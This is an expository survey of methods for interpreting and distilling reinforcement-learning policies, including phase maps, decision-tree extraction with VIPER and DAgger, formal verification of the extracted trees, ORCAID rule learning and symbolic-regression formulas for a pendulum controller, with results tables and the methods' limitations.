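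That inference goes beyond the evidence. The clustering used the robot's states, so the phases belong to the closed loop and need not exist as separate modes inside the network. A bouncing ball also has phases of falling, contact and rising, though no policy controls it. At the branch, the robot's momentum may already have determined which phase comes next, whatever the motors do.

The method also transferred poorly to other robots. One reason is that the entropy can be low simply because the robot stays in one cluster. A cluster that leads back to itself on 99% of steps and to one other cluster on the rest contributes an entropy of only 0.06. One that always moves on, but to its usual successor only 90% of the time and otherwise to a second, contributes 0.33. A follow-up by Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, therefore replaced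 the entropy with

C = Σᵢ p(i) (1 − Pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ,

which is high when the robot leaves each phase quickly and for the same destination. The new method stops adding clusters when the gain in C no longer justifies them. It also describes each step by its state, action, next state and next action, so that similar postures with different continuations can fall into different phases. The researchers compared the two methods on HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D, averaging over ten random seeds. They also measured how consistently the transitions circle the centre of the map in one direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

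| Robot | Phases, old → new method | C, old → new | Circling, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 → 10.3 | 0.174 → 0.462 | 0.371 → 0.670 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 → 7.7 | 0.775 → 0.846 | 0.614 → 0.756 |
| Walker2D | 6.3 → 12.3 | 0.007 → 0.023 | 0.403 → 0.476 |

The clearest improvement was in Ant, where the extra features alone raised circling to 0.645. For Walker2D, the gain in circling was much smaller than the spread between seeds, which was over 0.2 for both methods. C rose partly because the new method uses C to choose the number of phases.

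C also depends on how many time steps each phase lasts. A perfectly regular cycle scores 1 if each phase takes one time step, but 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if each takes ten. Walker2D's low score may therefore largely reflect long phases, and the same gait could score lower in a simulator with shorter time steps.

### Grouping states by action, value and movement

A decision tree can group states without a map. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, built one that looks for regions where the agent takes similar actions, expects similar returns and moves in similar ways. Like any decision tree, it repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one state variable. The difference is in how it rates a split:

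Q* = θ_A ΔI_A + θ_V ΔI_V + θ_D ΔI_D.

Each ΔI is the reduction in variation from the split, relative to the variation in the whole dataset. A stands for the action, V for the value and D for the change in state from one step to the next. The weights θ set their importance. The value of each recorded state is the return that followed it, so the method needs no critic. Each final region, or leaf, also stores the probabilities of moving to other leaves and the average time before each move.

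In a test with a vehicle on a straight road, one leaf of the tree covered positions from 1.1 to 1.32 and speeds from 0.021 to 0.045, and its action was to accelerate right. One could also read from the tree that the vehicle would accelerate left if its speed were at least 0.045. The thresholds define this group of states, so nobody has to guess a name for it.

Bewley and Lawry then applied the method to a continuous-action version of LunarLander, using 100,000 observations and a tree of 450 leaves. Although the task is symmetric, the craft received more reward when it approached from the left. From the right, it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then shuffled along the ground into position. It also righted itself smoothly when tilted one way but tended to overshoot when tilted the other, which is a sign of a poorly tuned controller.

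A tree with 450 leaves is hard to read directly, so Bewley and Lawry plotted it over two variables at a time, averaging over the others, and traced likely paths between leaves. The method needs variables with a clear meaning, so it could not replace the Atari maps unless someone first extracted objects from the pixels.

### Distortions in the maps

Reading a strategy from a t-SNE map assumes the map's clusters exist in the original data. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the method on data whose structure they knew. Two clusters looked about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out, because the widths σᵢ adapt to local density. Three clusters could appear equally far apart when one pair was five times as distant as another. 500 random points in 100 dimensions formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2.

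Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that strongly and barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same map, so readers cannot judge the strength of a clustering from the map. In the formula for p(j|i), adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. For example, adding 100 to the earlier squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 gives 101, 104 and 109. The three states would then be almost equally far away, at distances of 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4, but their shares would still be 81%, 18% and 1%.

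Bergam and colleagues also found that maps can hide structure. Adding one point at the centre of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions destroyed the two clusters that t-SNE had shown. In a set of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA mostly separated them. A rare game state that the network represents very differently from all others could disappear into an ordinary cluster in the same way. Reducing the data with PCA first, as the Atari studies did, removes the exact cancellation but does not solve the problem. Preliminary tests of UMAP showed similar failures.

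These distortions carry over into any model built on the map. The Breakout and Pacman graphs used t-SNE coordinates as input, and the HalfCheetah phases used UMAP coordinates. The first HalfCheetah study reported ten phases, but over ten seeds the same method found an average of 8.0 (standard deviation 1.8). Repeating the projection with other seeds and settings shows which clusters are stable, and distances within and between clusters in the original space show how separate they are.

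### Testing whether the policy uses a property

Even a real cluster may be labelled with the wrong feature. If a cluster contains the Seaquest states with low oxygen, those states may also share a flickering oxygen bar or a particular submarine position, and the network could be responding to either. An ICML reviewer raised this problem about a split that Zahavy and colleagues attributed to a change in the score, asking how they knew that the cause was not the disappearance of a pink object from the screen.

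A direct way to look for a property is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts it from the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) begins by training linear probes to predict where an agent in the box-pushing game Sokoban will move and in which directions it will push the boxes. But a probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the output, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

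To show that a policy uses a property, researchers have to change that property and watch the agent's actions, for example by editing the game. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) built a Q-network whose states form clear clusters by action and expected return, but their edits to two games showed that the agent lacked a general grasp of pellets or formations. When they placed an extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man next to a path the agent had followed in training, the agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten. When they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships.

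Another option is to edit the activations. In the Seaquest example, let δ be the average h of the low-oxygen cluster minus that of a high-oxygen cluster. Adding δ to the activations in a high-oxygen state changes the preference for "up" over "fire" by

(w_up − w_fire) · δ.

If this is near zero, the difference between the two clusters has almost no effect on that choice. If it is large, and random vectors of the same length have little effect, the difference affects the choice, but that difference may reflect more than oxygen. To isolate oxygen, the investigator can edit only the oxygen bar on the screen, measure how far h moves along δ, and add only that part of the movement to the original activations.

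Researchers have made such edits to policies with memory, whose hidden state carries over from step to step. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023), pushing a walking controller's hidden state along the direction in which it was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, while perpendicular pushes had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the controller uses its position along the cycle to time its steps. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that, in mazes and video games, disturbed hidden states mostly returned to the same cycle, though in Bossfight and Bigfish they could first wander for a long time. Such a return shows that the cycle is stable, but it doesn't show what the cycle represents.

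The HalfCheetah policy has no memory, so a test of its branch would have to change the pitching speed itself. Yasui and colleagues ran neither of two tests that could help explain the branch. The first would pause the simulator in phase 5, change the robot's actual speed and count how often phase 6 follows. The second would change only the speed reading sent to the policy. If the stride changes in the first test but not in the second, the robot's mechanics are enough to explain the branch. If it changes in both, the policy's response to that reading helps determine the stride.

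## A decision tree extracted from a Pong player

A decision tree makes it easy to see which properties a policy uses, because each split compares a variable with a threshold. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used a method called VIPER to copy a DQN that plays the Atari game Pong into a decision tree. The tree won every point, as the network did. They also proved properties of several trees that would have been hard to prove for a network. Fitting a tree to recordings of the network's games is not enough to extract one this good.

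### How copying errors build up

Suppose a copy picks the same action as the network in 99% of the states the network visits. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through 200 steps without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single error may be harmless, but it can lead to a state that the network never visited and the training data do not cover. The copy's error rate there may be far above 1%, and each error can take it further from familiar states.

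*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how much worse a copy can perform than the original policy (the "expert"). If the copy's error rate is ε on the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps the copy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the copy can make an error at any of the T steps, and each error can raise the cost of every later step. For T = 200 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 400, but no episode can cost more than 200, so 99% agreement does not guarantee that the copy avoids even the maximum cost.

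In one cited example, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. When given the correct previous item, it is wrong 1% of the time, so it makes an expected 2 mistakes in 200 predictions. When it must use its own previous answers, errors carry over and the expected number rises to 76.

Ross and colleagues saw the same problem in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, they fitted a steering controller to a human's laps. Adding more laps did not reduce how often it fell off the track, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the controller trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no examples of Mario standing right in front of an obstacle.

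### DAgger: training on the copy's own states

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the expert would do in those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Fit a new copy to the whole dataset and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that does best in validation.

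With one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Mario travelled about 3,000 units on stages that average about 4,250 units in length. Labeling the states in step 3 is laborious for a human expert, but a trained network can label thousands in seconds.

DAgger guarantees that the copy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate, over all the collected states, of the best copy of the chosen kind, and u is the most reward that one error can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any error within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one error can lose the game, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again proportional to T².

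### VIPER line by line

DAgger treats all errors alike. In Pong, many moves make no difference while the ball is flying away, but a wrong move just before it arrives loses the point. VIPER uses the network's Q-values to give such critical states more weight:

1. Start with an empty dataset and let the network be the first player.
2. Play M games with the current player.
3. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the dataset.
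4. Draw a new sample from the dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
5. Fit a decision tree to this sample with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm. This tree is the next player.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds and return the best tree.

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 games.

The weight w(s) is the difference in expected return between the best and worst actions. A state with Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 has a weight of 0.2. If the last value is −20 instead, the weight is 25, so the state is sampled 125 times as often. This measure is cautious, because the tree might only confuse the two best actions, which would reduce the expected return by 0.1 in either state. Critic errors also inflate the weight, just as they inflate PolicyExplainer's criticality score.

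For networks that output action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of each probability. A state's weight is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest action probabilities. With probabilities of 90% and 1%, for example, the weight is 4.5. A network can strongly favour one action even when the choice barely affects the return, so this substitute may emphasise the wrong states.

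### Why counting errors can mislead

The theory behind VIPER starts from an exact relation. The return that a copy π̂ loses compared with the network is the expected sum, over the steps of the copy's own episodes, of

V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)),

the return given up by the copy's action at each step. From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a guarantee that the lost return is at most Tε plus a small term, where ε is now an average error weighted by w(s). The factor u has disappeared, because each error counts according to the state in which it happens.

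Suppose a copy errs in 1% of states over 200 steps. An error in the most critical states could reduce future reward by 100, but the copy errs only where the worst action would reduce it by 0.5. Ignoring small terms, DAgger's bound on the lost reward is 200 × 0.01 × 100 = 200, while the new bound is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. However, the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have. The guarantee therefore applies to Q-DAgger, an idealised version of VIPER, and the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

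The paper also gives an example in which the copy with fewer errors gets less reward. In one version, an agent starts at position 0 in a row of positions from −9 to 9. It gets a reward of 30 for going down at −8 and 29.5 for reaching 9. It gets nothing for walking past −8 to −9, and going down anywhere else ends the episode with no reward. The expert walks left to −8 and goes down. The only copies available are "always left" and "always right".

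| Copy | Errors on its own path | Return | Return given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 (at −8) | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 (at 0 to 8) | 29.5 | 0.5 |

"Always left" makes fewer errors than "always right" but earns a far lower return. The first eight errors of "always right" do not reduce the achievable return, because the expert could still turn back and collect the 30.

VIPER's weights would not solve this problem. They are based on the loss from the worst action in each state, not from the action the copy takes. That loss is the full 30 everywhere from −8 to 8, so all the errors in the table get the same weight and "always left" still scores better. The weights help only when some states are more dangerous than others, as in Pong.

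### Tree sizes and returns

The Pong network takes screen images as input, while the tree takes the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's paddle. The return is points won minus points lost, with a maximum of 21. The table gives the smallest tree with which each method reached a given return. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 splits and 385 leaves.

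| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are 4 to 27 times smaller, probably because they use fewer splits on unimportant states. Gaining the last point makes the tree six times larger. Someone who wants to understand the strategy may learn more from the 127-node tree, although even that has 64 leaves.

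The tree wins every point without the opponent's paddle position as an input. The network's screen input included that paddle, and the network may have used it. The tree's perfect return therefore does not show that it relies on the same information as the network.

In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, a tree with one split and two leaves reached the maximum return of 200. An earlier method, which trained a tree directly instead of copying a network, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

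### What a solver can prove about a tree

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Atari tree always wins, because they had no equations for the game's motion. They instead used a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player only has to keep the ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The network and a 31-node tree both got the maximum return of 250 in 50 test games.

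Within each region of the toy game's state space, the tree's action is constant and the next state is a linear function of the current one, so whether the tree can lose can be expressed as a set of linear inequalities. The researchers used Z3, an automatic solver, to search for a ball in the upper half of the screen that would not be moving up again within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to cross the screen twice. If no such ball exists, the paddle always returns the ball, because the same argument applies after every bounce.

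Z3 found a counterexample that had not come up in the test games. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a split at the top of the tree to override it. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, though that makes the game easier without correcting the policy. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

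They also proved that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the motion.

Stability is a stronger property. A controller is stable if the system returns to its target from every starting state in some region around that target. One can prove this with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves. For example, s² is a Lyapunov function for the one-dimensional machine with s′ = 0.99 s, because each step multiplies s² by about 0.98.

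The cart-pole network and its tree both had perfect returns, but neither was stable, because the task only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. To get a stable tree, the researchers made one that copied a different controller, calculated from the equations of motion by a standard method of control theory. This tree had three nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf. Using a polynomial approximation of the motion, they proved it stable for starting states in which every variable is within 0.03 of the target.

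A policy is robust if small changes in the state do not change its action. For the 769-node Atari tree, the researchers calculated how far the state variables could move before the action changed. At five random states, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took under three seconds. They ran the same test on a neural network with Reluplex, a leading verification tool in 2018. Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. A robust policy is not necessarily good, since a policy that always takes the same action is perfectly robust.

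None of these proofs covers the network that the tree came from. In toy Pong, the original network returned the ball that the tree missed, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network would miss others. The stable tree did not come from a network, and the network in the Reluplex test was not the DQN that the Atari tree was extracted from.

### Slanted splits and linear formulas

VIPER's trees become large partly because each split tests only one variable. The tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and halving the height of the steps doubles their number. A split on a weighted sum of variables, such as x + v ≤ 1, can follow the diagonal directly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that fits trees with such splits, called oblique trees, to DQN and PPO agents.

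The other reason is that each leaf usually has a constant action. To copy the controller a = −0.21 s to within 0.01 for s between −1 and 1, a tree needs 21 constant leaves, but a single leaf is enough if it can contain a linear formula. ORCAID, the 2026 rule-extraction method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, combines slanted splits with linear leaves, for policies with continuous actions. After sampling states around those that the policy visits, it works as follows:

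1. Fit a linear formula for each action to all the sampled points. If the error is small enough, stop and make this a leaf.
2. Otherwise, generate many random slanted splits, each passing through a few of the points.
3. Fit separate formulas on the two sides of each split, and score the split by the weighted error (N_L/N) E_L + (N_R/N) E_R. N_L and N_R are the numbers of points on the left and right, N is their total, and E_L and E_R are the mean squared errors.
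4. Improve the best split with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates, then repeat the process on each side.
5. Remove variables from the leaf formulas if they contribute little.
6. Merge neighbouring regions if one formula fits both well enough, and simplify the conditions that define them.
7. Run the result in the environment, collect the states where its action differs greatly from the network's, and refit, as in DAgger. Stop when the return no longer improves.

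In Mountain Car with a continuous push, this produced two rules. In one region, the push is 0.8x + 0.4, and in the other it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. ORCAID scales both variables to lie between 0 and 1, so the first formula always pushes right and the second always pushes left. The two rules performed as well as the network.

Step 7 matters only for some tasks. Without it, the return on Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that swims through a fluid, fell from 90% to 72% of the network's return. The return on a simple pendulum stayed at 92%.

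### ORCAID on nine control tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three policies for each of nine tasks and copied each policy three times. The table gives the averages for ORCAID and for ordinary trees with constant leaves, which they also trained with DAgger. "Return" is the copy's return as a percentage of the policy's. "Error" is the mean squared difference between the copy's actions and the policy's, times 1,000. "Size" is how many numbers it takes to write down the copy's conditions and formulas.

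| Task | ORCAID return | ORCAID error | ORCAID size | Tree return | Tree error | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 | 17 | 24 | 99 | 20 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 24 | 59 | 93 | 37 | 1,625 |
| LunarLander | 90 | 71 | 316 | 39 | 102 | 4,099 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 | 15 | 19 | 85 | 7 | 848 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 | 12 | 146 | 5 | 42 | 4,147 |
| Reacher | 80 | 3 | 457 | 56 | 7 | 3,328 |
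| Swimmer | 90 | 59 | 62 | 95 | 58 | 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89 | 51 | 720 | 17 | 56 | 4,238 |
| HalfCheetah | 78 | 51 | 3,215 | 47 | 72 | 6,032 |

(For HalfCheetah, the paper's detailed results give ORCAID 84% at the same tree depth.)

ORCAID's models are smaller in every task, by a factor of almost 45 for Inverted Pendulum but less than 2 for HalfCheetah. The closest competitor was Cubist, an older method that also uses linear formulas in its rules but tests one variable at a time. Cubist had a lower error in seven of the nine tasks and a higher return in four, so ORCAID's main advantage over it is size. For Reacher, a robot arm that moves to a target, Cubist reached 81% with 4,820 numbers and ORCAID reached 80% with 457.

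The results also show that models with similar errors can earn very different returns. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the ordinary tree's error was only 10% higher than ORCAID's, but it earned 17% of the network's return, compared with 89% for ORCAID. In Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's return and Cubist earned 69%. Small errors in the action can make a balancing robot fall, and the average error does not show whether they occur at critical moments.

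Lopez-Miguel and colleagues increased the size of each model until the error stopped falling. For Cubist on Inverted Pendulum, this led to four rules and a return of 82%. A single linear formula with four coefficients was simpler and had a higher return, 101%, but they selected for fidelity and so passed it over because its error was about twice as high.

The benefit of larger models also varies by task. In Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID's return rose from 19% with 23 numbers to 103% with 146, then fell to 93% with 313. In HalfCheetah, the return was still rising at the largest size tested, 3,215 numbers, which is far too many for anyone to follow. The researchers asked six language models to compare how understandable the copies were, and left tests with people for later work.

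### Using the rules to improve the network

Extracted rules can also help find weaknesses in the original policy. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues introduced a method that extracts rules from a policy and generalises them using knowledge of the task. Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026) give an example in *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*. If an agent has learned to go south when there is food to the south, the corresponding rules for east and west should also hold.

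For ORCAID, the researchers used mirror symmetry. They took a rule, reversed the sign of one or more variables in its condition and left its action formula unchanged. They then used the formula's action wherever the new condition held and the network's action everywhere else. If the return rose significantly, the network had been acting suboptimally in that region.

They tested seven tasks, leaving out Mountain Car and Pendulum because their policies were already optimal. The next table covers the simplest version of the test, with one mirrored rule and one reversed variable. For each policy and copy, they tried 25 mirrored rules at each model size, starting with the smallest model and stopping once they found an improvement.

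| Task | Runs with an improvement | Largest gain in return |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 89% | 5.8% |
| Inverted Pendulum | 33% | 15% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 50% | 4.6% |
| Reacher | 0% | none |
| Swimmer | 100% | 2.5% |
| Hopper | 100% | 5.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2.9% |

An inaccurate copy could still be useful, and for Swimmer a model with only two regions was sometimes enough. In one such model, one region covers states where the body is folded and the tip has little upward speed. The researchers interpret this region as the power stroke. They reversed the sign of the second joint's angle in the region's condition and suggested that if this raises the return, the network has not fully learned the symmetry of swimming.

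That explanation is less certain than the gain. A true mirror image of the swimmer would reverse every joint angle and the motor torques, whereas this test reversed one variable and kept the formulas for the torques. A higher return proves that the new action is better in that region, but symmetry may not be the reason. ORCAID was also not always the best source of rules. In Inverted Double Pendulum, Cubist's rules led to improvement in 83% of runs.

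### Linear policies from recorded data

DAgger, VIPER and ORCAID all need to query the network in new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method that needs only a fixed set of recordings, including the Q-values of every action. It produces a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the state variables and gives higher-scoring actions higher probabilities.

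The method rests on a lower bound for the difference in expected return between the linear policy and the expert:

J(linear) − J(expert) ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

A is the average advantage of the linear policy's actions in the states the expert visits. It is negative if those actions are worse than the expert's. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The formula assumes that Q-values are at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

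In practice, this guarantee is extremely weak. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 495,000 D². If D is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of about 50, half the largest possible return, and if D is 0.1, it allows a loss of 4,950, far more than the largest possible return. A linear copy of a complicated policy will almost certainly differ from it by more than 0.1 in some state. The largest difference also cannot be determined from recordings, because it may occur in a state they do not contain.

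The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Dispoto and colleagues train the copy to maximise the average advantage minus a penalty for squared differences in action probabilities, which replaces D². The penalty alone amounts to ordinary imitation. The advantage term also takes into account how each difference affects the expected return.

They tested this on an inverted pendulum with 100 actions, in which the force is three times the sine of the action's value, so several actions produce nearly the same force. Ordinary imitation penalises the copy for choosing a different action from the expert even if the force is the same, but the advantage term does not. Adding the term raised the average return and made it vary less between runs. In Mountain Car with 50 actions, ordinary imitation was already good enough.

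The third test was a trading program that used decision trees to estimate the value of buying an asset or selling it short (betting on a fall in its price). A standard measure of feature importance gave substantial weight to most of its many inputs. In the linear copy, the two weights that stood out were those on the volumes traders were offering to buy and to sell at the best current prices. The copy bought when the buy volume was larger and sold short when the sell volume was larger. This rule makes economic sense, since more demand than supply tends to push the price up, and it was profitable, at least without transaction costs.

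This copy is the easiest to read of all those in these studies. But a linear policy can only express a linear rule, however complicated the original is. A similar profit also does not prove that the trading program followed the same rule as the copy. Testing that would mean comparing their decisions state by state, especially when the two volumes are nearly equal or the other inputs point the opposite way.

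## Formulas extracted from a pendulum controller, and how they fail

Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical expression that reproduces the network's actions in a given set of states. It chooses the expression's variables, operations and constants, whereas fitting a linear policy adjusts only the weights of a rule whose form the researcher has fixed in advance.

### Searching for a formula by evolution

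Most symbolic regression programs store a formula as an expression tree, with variables and constants at the end nodes and operations at the branching nodes. For a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, if cos θ is one of the inputs, the formula −2.5 × ω × cos θ has five nodes: two multiplications, one constant and two variables.

A mutation produces a new formula by making a small change to the tree. It might change −2.5 to −2.7, turn a multiplication into an addition to give −2.5 × ω + cos θ, or replace the whole branch −2.5 × ω with a single variable. Crossover swaps branches between two formulas.

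Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the search in PySR, a widely used open-source tool. With its default settings, it works roughly as follows:

1. Create 40 separate populations of 1,000 random three-node formulas, such as 3.2 + x.
2. Pick 12 formulas at random from a population. The most accurate one wins with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't win, the second-best gets the same chance, and so on.
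3. Mutate a copy of the winner or, in about 1% of cases, cross two winners. Accept some changes that make the formula worse, but fewer as the round goes on.
4. Put the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population. Removing the oldest instead of the worst makes it harder for an early success to take over.
5. After many repetitions, simplify the formulas algebraically and tune their constants with a standard optimisation method.
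6. Move some formulas between populations and start the next round.

Simplifying after every mutation would discard some useful intermediate formulas. For example, it would reduce x·x − x·x to zero, but one more mutation can turn that expression into x·x − x·y.

A longer formula can always fit the data at least as well as a shorter one, so the user sets a limit on complexity. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by its number of nodes, though users can give more weight to operations they find hard to read. PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. These formulas form a Pareto front, on which any gain in accuracy requires a more complex formula.

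Someone still has to choose one formula from the front. Suppose it contains these four:

| Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.09 |

*Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils reinforcement-learning strategies for an algebra problem, gives the software's default rule for choosing a formula. Among formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest, here 0.135, the rule picks the one with the highest score, which is the fall in the logarithm of the error per added node. Going from 7 nodes to 9 halves the error, for a score of 0.35, while the next ten nodes score only 0.01 each, so the rule selects the nine-node formula.

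This may not be the best choice for a formula that has to perform a task. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that taking the formula with the lowest error consistently gave better results in reinforcement learning, though it distilled learning algorithms, not policies. A low error also doesn't show that a formula has the right structure, because formulas with different structures can have similar errors, as *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) points out.

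### From a pendulum network to a formula

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, extracted formulas from a network that swings up a pendulum and balances it. The angle θ is 0 when the pendulum is upright, and the action a is the motor's torque, limited to between −2 and 2. The angular acceleration is

15 sin θ + 3a.

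The first term is gravity, which can reach 15, while the motor can contribute at most 6. Like the engine in Mountain Car, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly and has to build up energy over several swings. The penalty at each step is θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001a², with θ between −π and π, and an episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. A pendulum that hangs motionless receives a penalty of π², or about 9.87, per step and 1,974 per episode.

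The researchers built their formulas in three stages:

1. They trained a network with TD3, using cos θ, sin θ and ω as inputs.
2. They took a random sample of the states that TD3 had recorded during training and used PySR to fit formulas to the network's actions in them. They allowed only basic arithmetic, because functions such as tanh gave similar returns with longer formulas.
3. They kept the form of each formula but retuned its constants to raise the return. One version used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many sets of constants and moves towards the successful ones. Another calculated how the return changes with each constant and followed the gradient.

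They also trained a network with only ten neurons to copy the original.

Without the third stage, the controller's average return was −1,061, compared with −149 for the network. Retuning raised the controller's return to −207 with gradients and −165 with CMA-ES. The second stage minimises only the average error in the action, and that error was also a poor guide to the return of the trees copied from the Hopper robot.

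### Reading the formula

After multiplying out the brackets and rounding, the formula retuned with gradients is

a = −2.51 ω cos θ − 8.05 sin θ cos θ − 0.70 sin θ.

- The first term depends on the motion. Above the horizontal, cos θ is positive, so the torque opposes the motion and brakes the pendulum. Below the horizontal, cos θ is negative, so the torque follows the motion and makes each swing higher.
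- The second term acts like a spring near the top, pushing the pendulum back towards upright. Below the horizontal it changes sign and pushes towards the bottom, in the same direction as gravity.
- The third term pushes towards upright everywhere, but only weakly.

For example, if the pendulum is at rest and leaning by 0.1 radians, the formula gives a torque of −0.87. The motor then contributes −2.61 to the acceleration and gravity contributes 1.50, so the pendulum moves back towards upright. Near the bottom, a speed of 1 radian per second already makes the first term larger than the motor's limit. The formula therefore applies full torque in the direction of motion during much of the swing-up.

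Cyranka and colleagues compared their formulas with an earlier one by Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*:

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27.

Dividing by cos θ changes the sign of the speed term at the horizontal, as multiplying by it does, so this formula also brakes above the horizontal and adds energy below it. The constant 0.27 makes the formula treat left and right slightly differently. Unlike the other formulas, it was not copied from a policy network. Landajuela and colleagues trained a recurrent network to propose formulas with high returns. They distilled existing policies only for tasks with several action variables, and the pendulum has one.

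### The same formulas in a different simulator

A simulator approximates continuous motion in steps of h seconds. The simulator used for training updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the angle, a method called semi-implicit Euler. Explicit Euler uses the old speed for the angle:

- semi-implicit: θ′ = θ + hω′
- explicit: θ′ = θ + hω

In both cases, ω′ = ω + h(15 sin θ + 3a). Both methods approach the true motion as h shrinks. Cyranka and colleagues tested each controller with both methods and two step sizes, without further training. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

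| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| Ten-neuron copy | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Own formula, CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Own formula, gradients | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |

In the training simulator, the Landajuela formula performs as well as the network. Under explicit Euler with the same time step, its loss is about five times as large. The results for the 0.025-second time step are not directly comparable with the others, because ten seconds contain twice as many steps. This is enough to explain why the network's loss doubles from 149 to 298.

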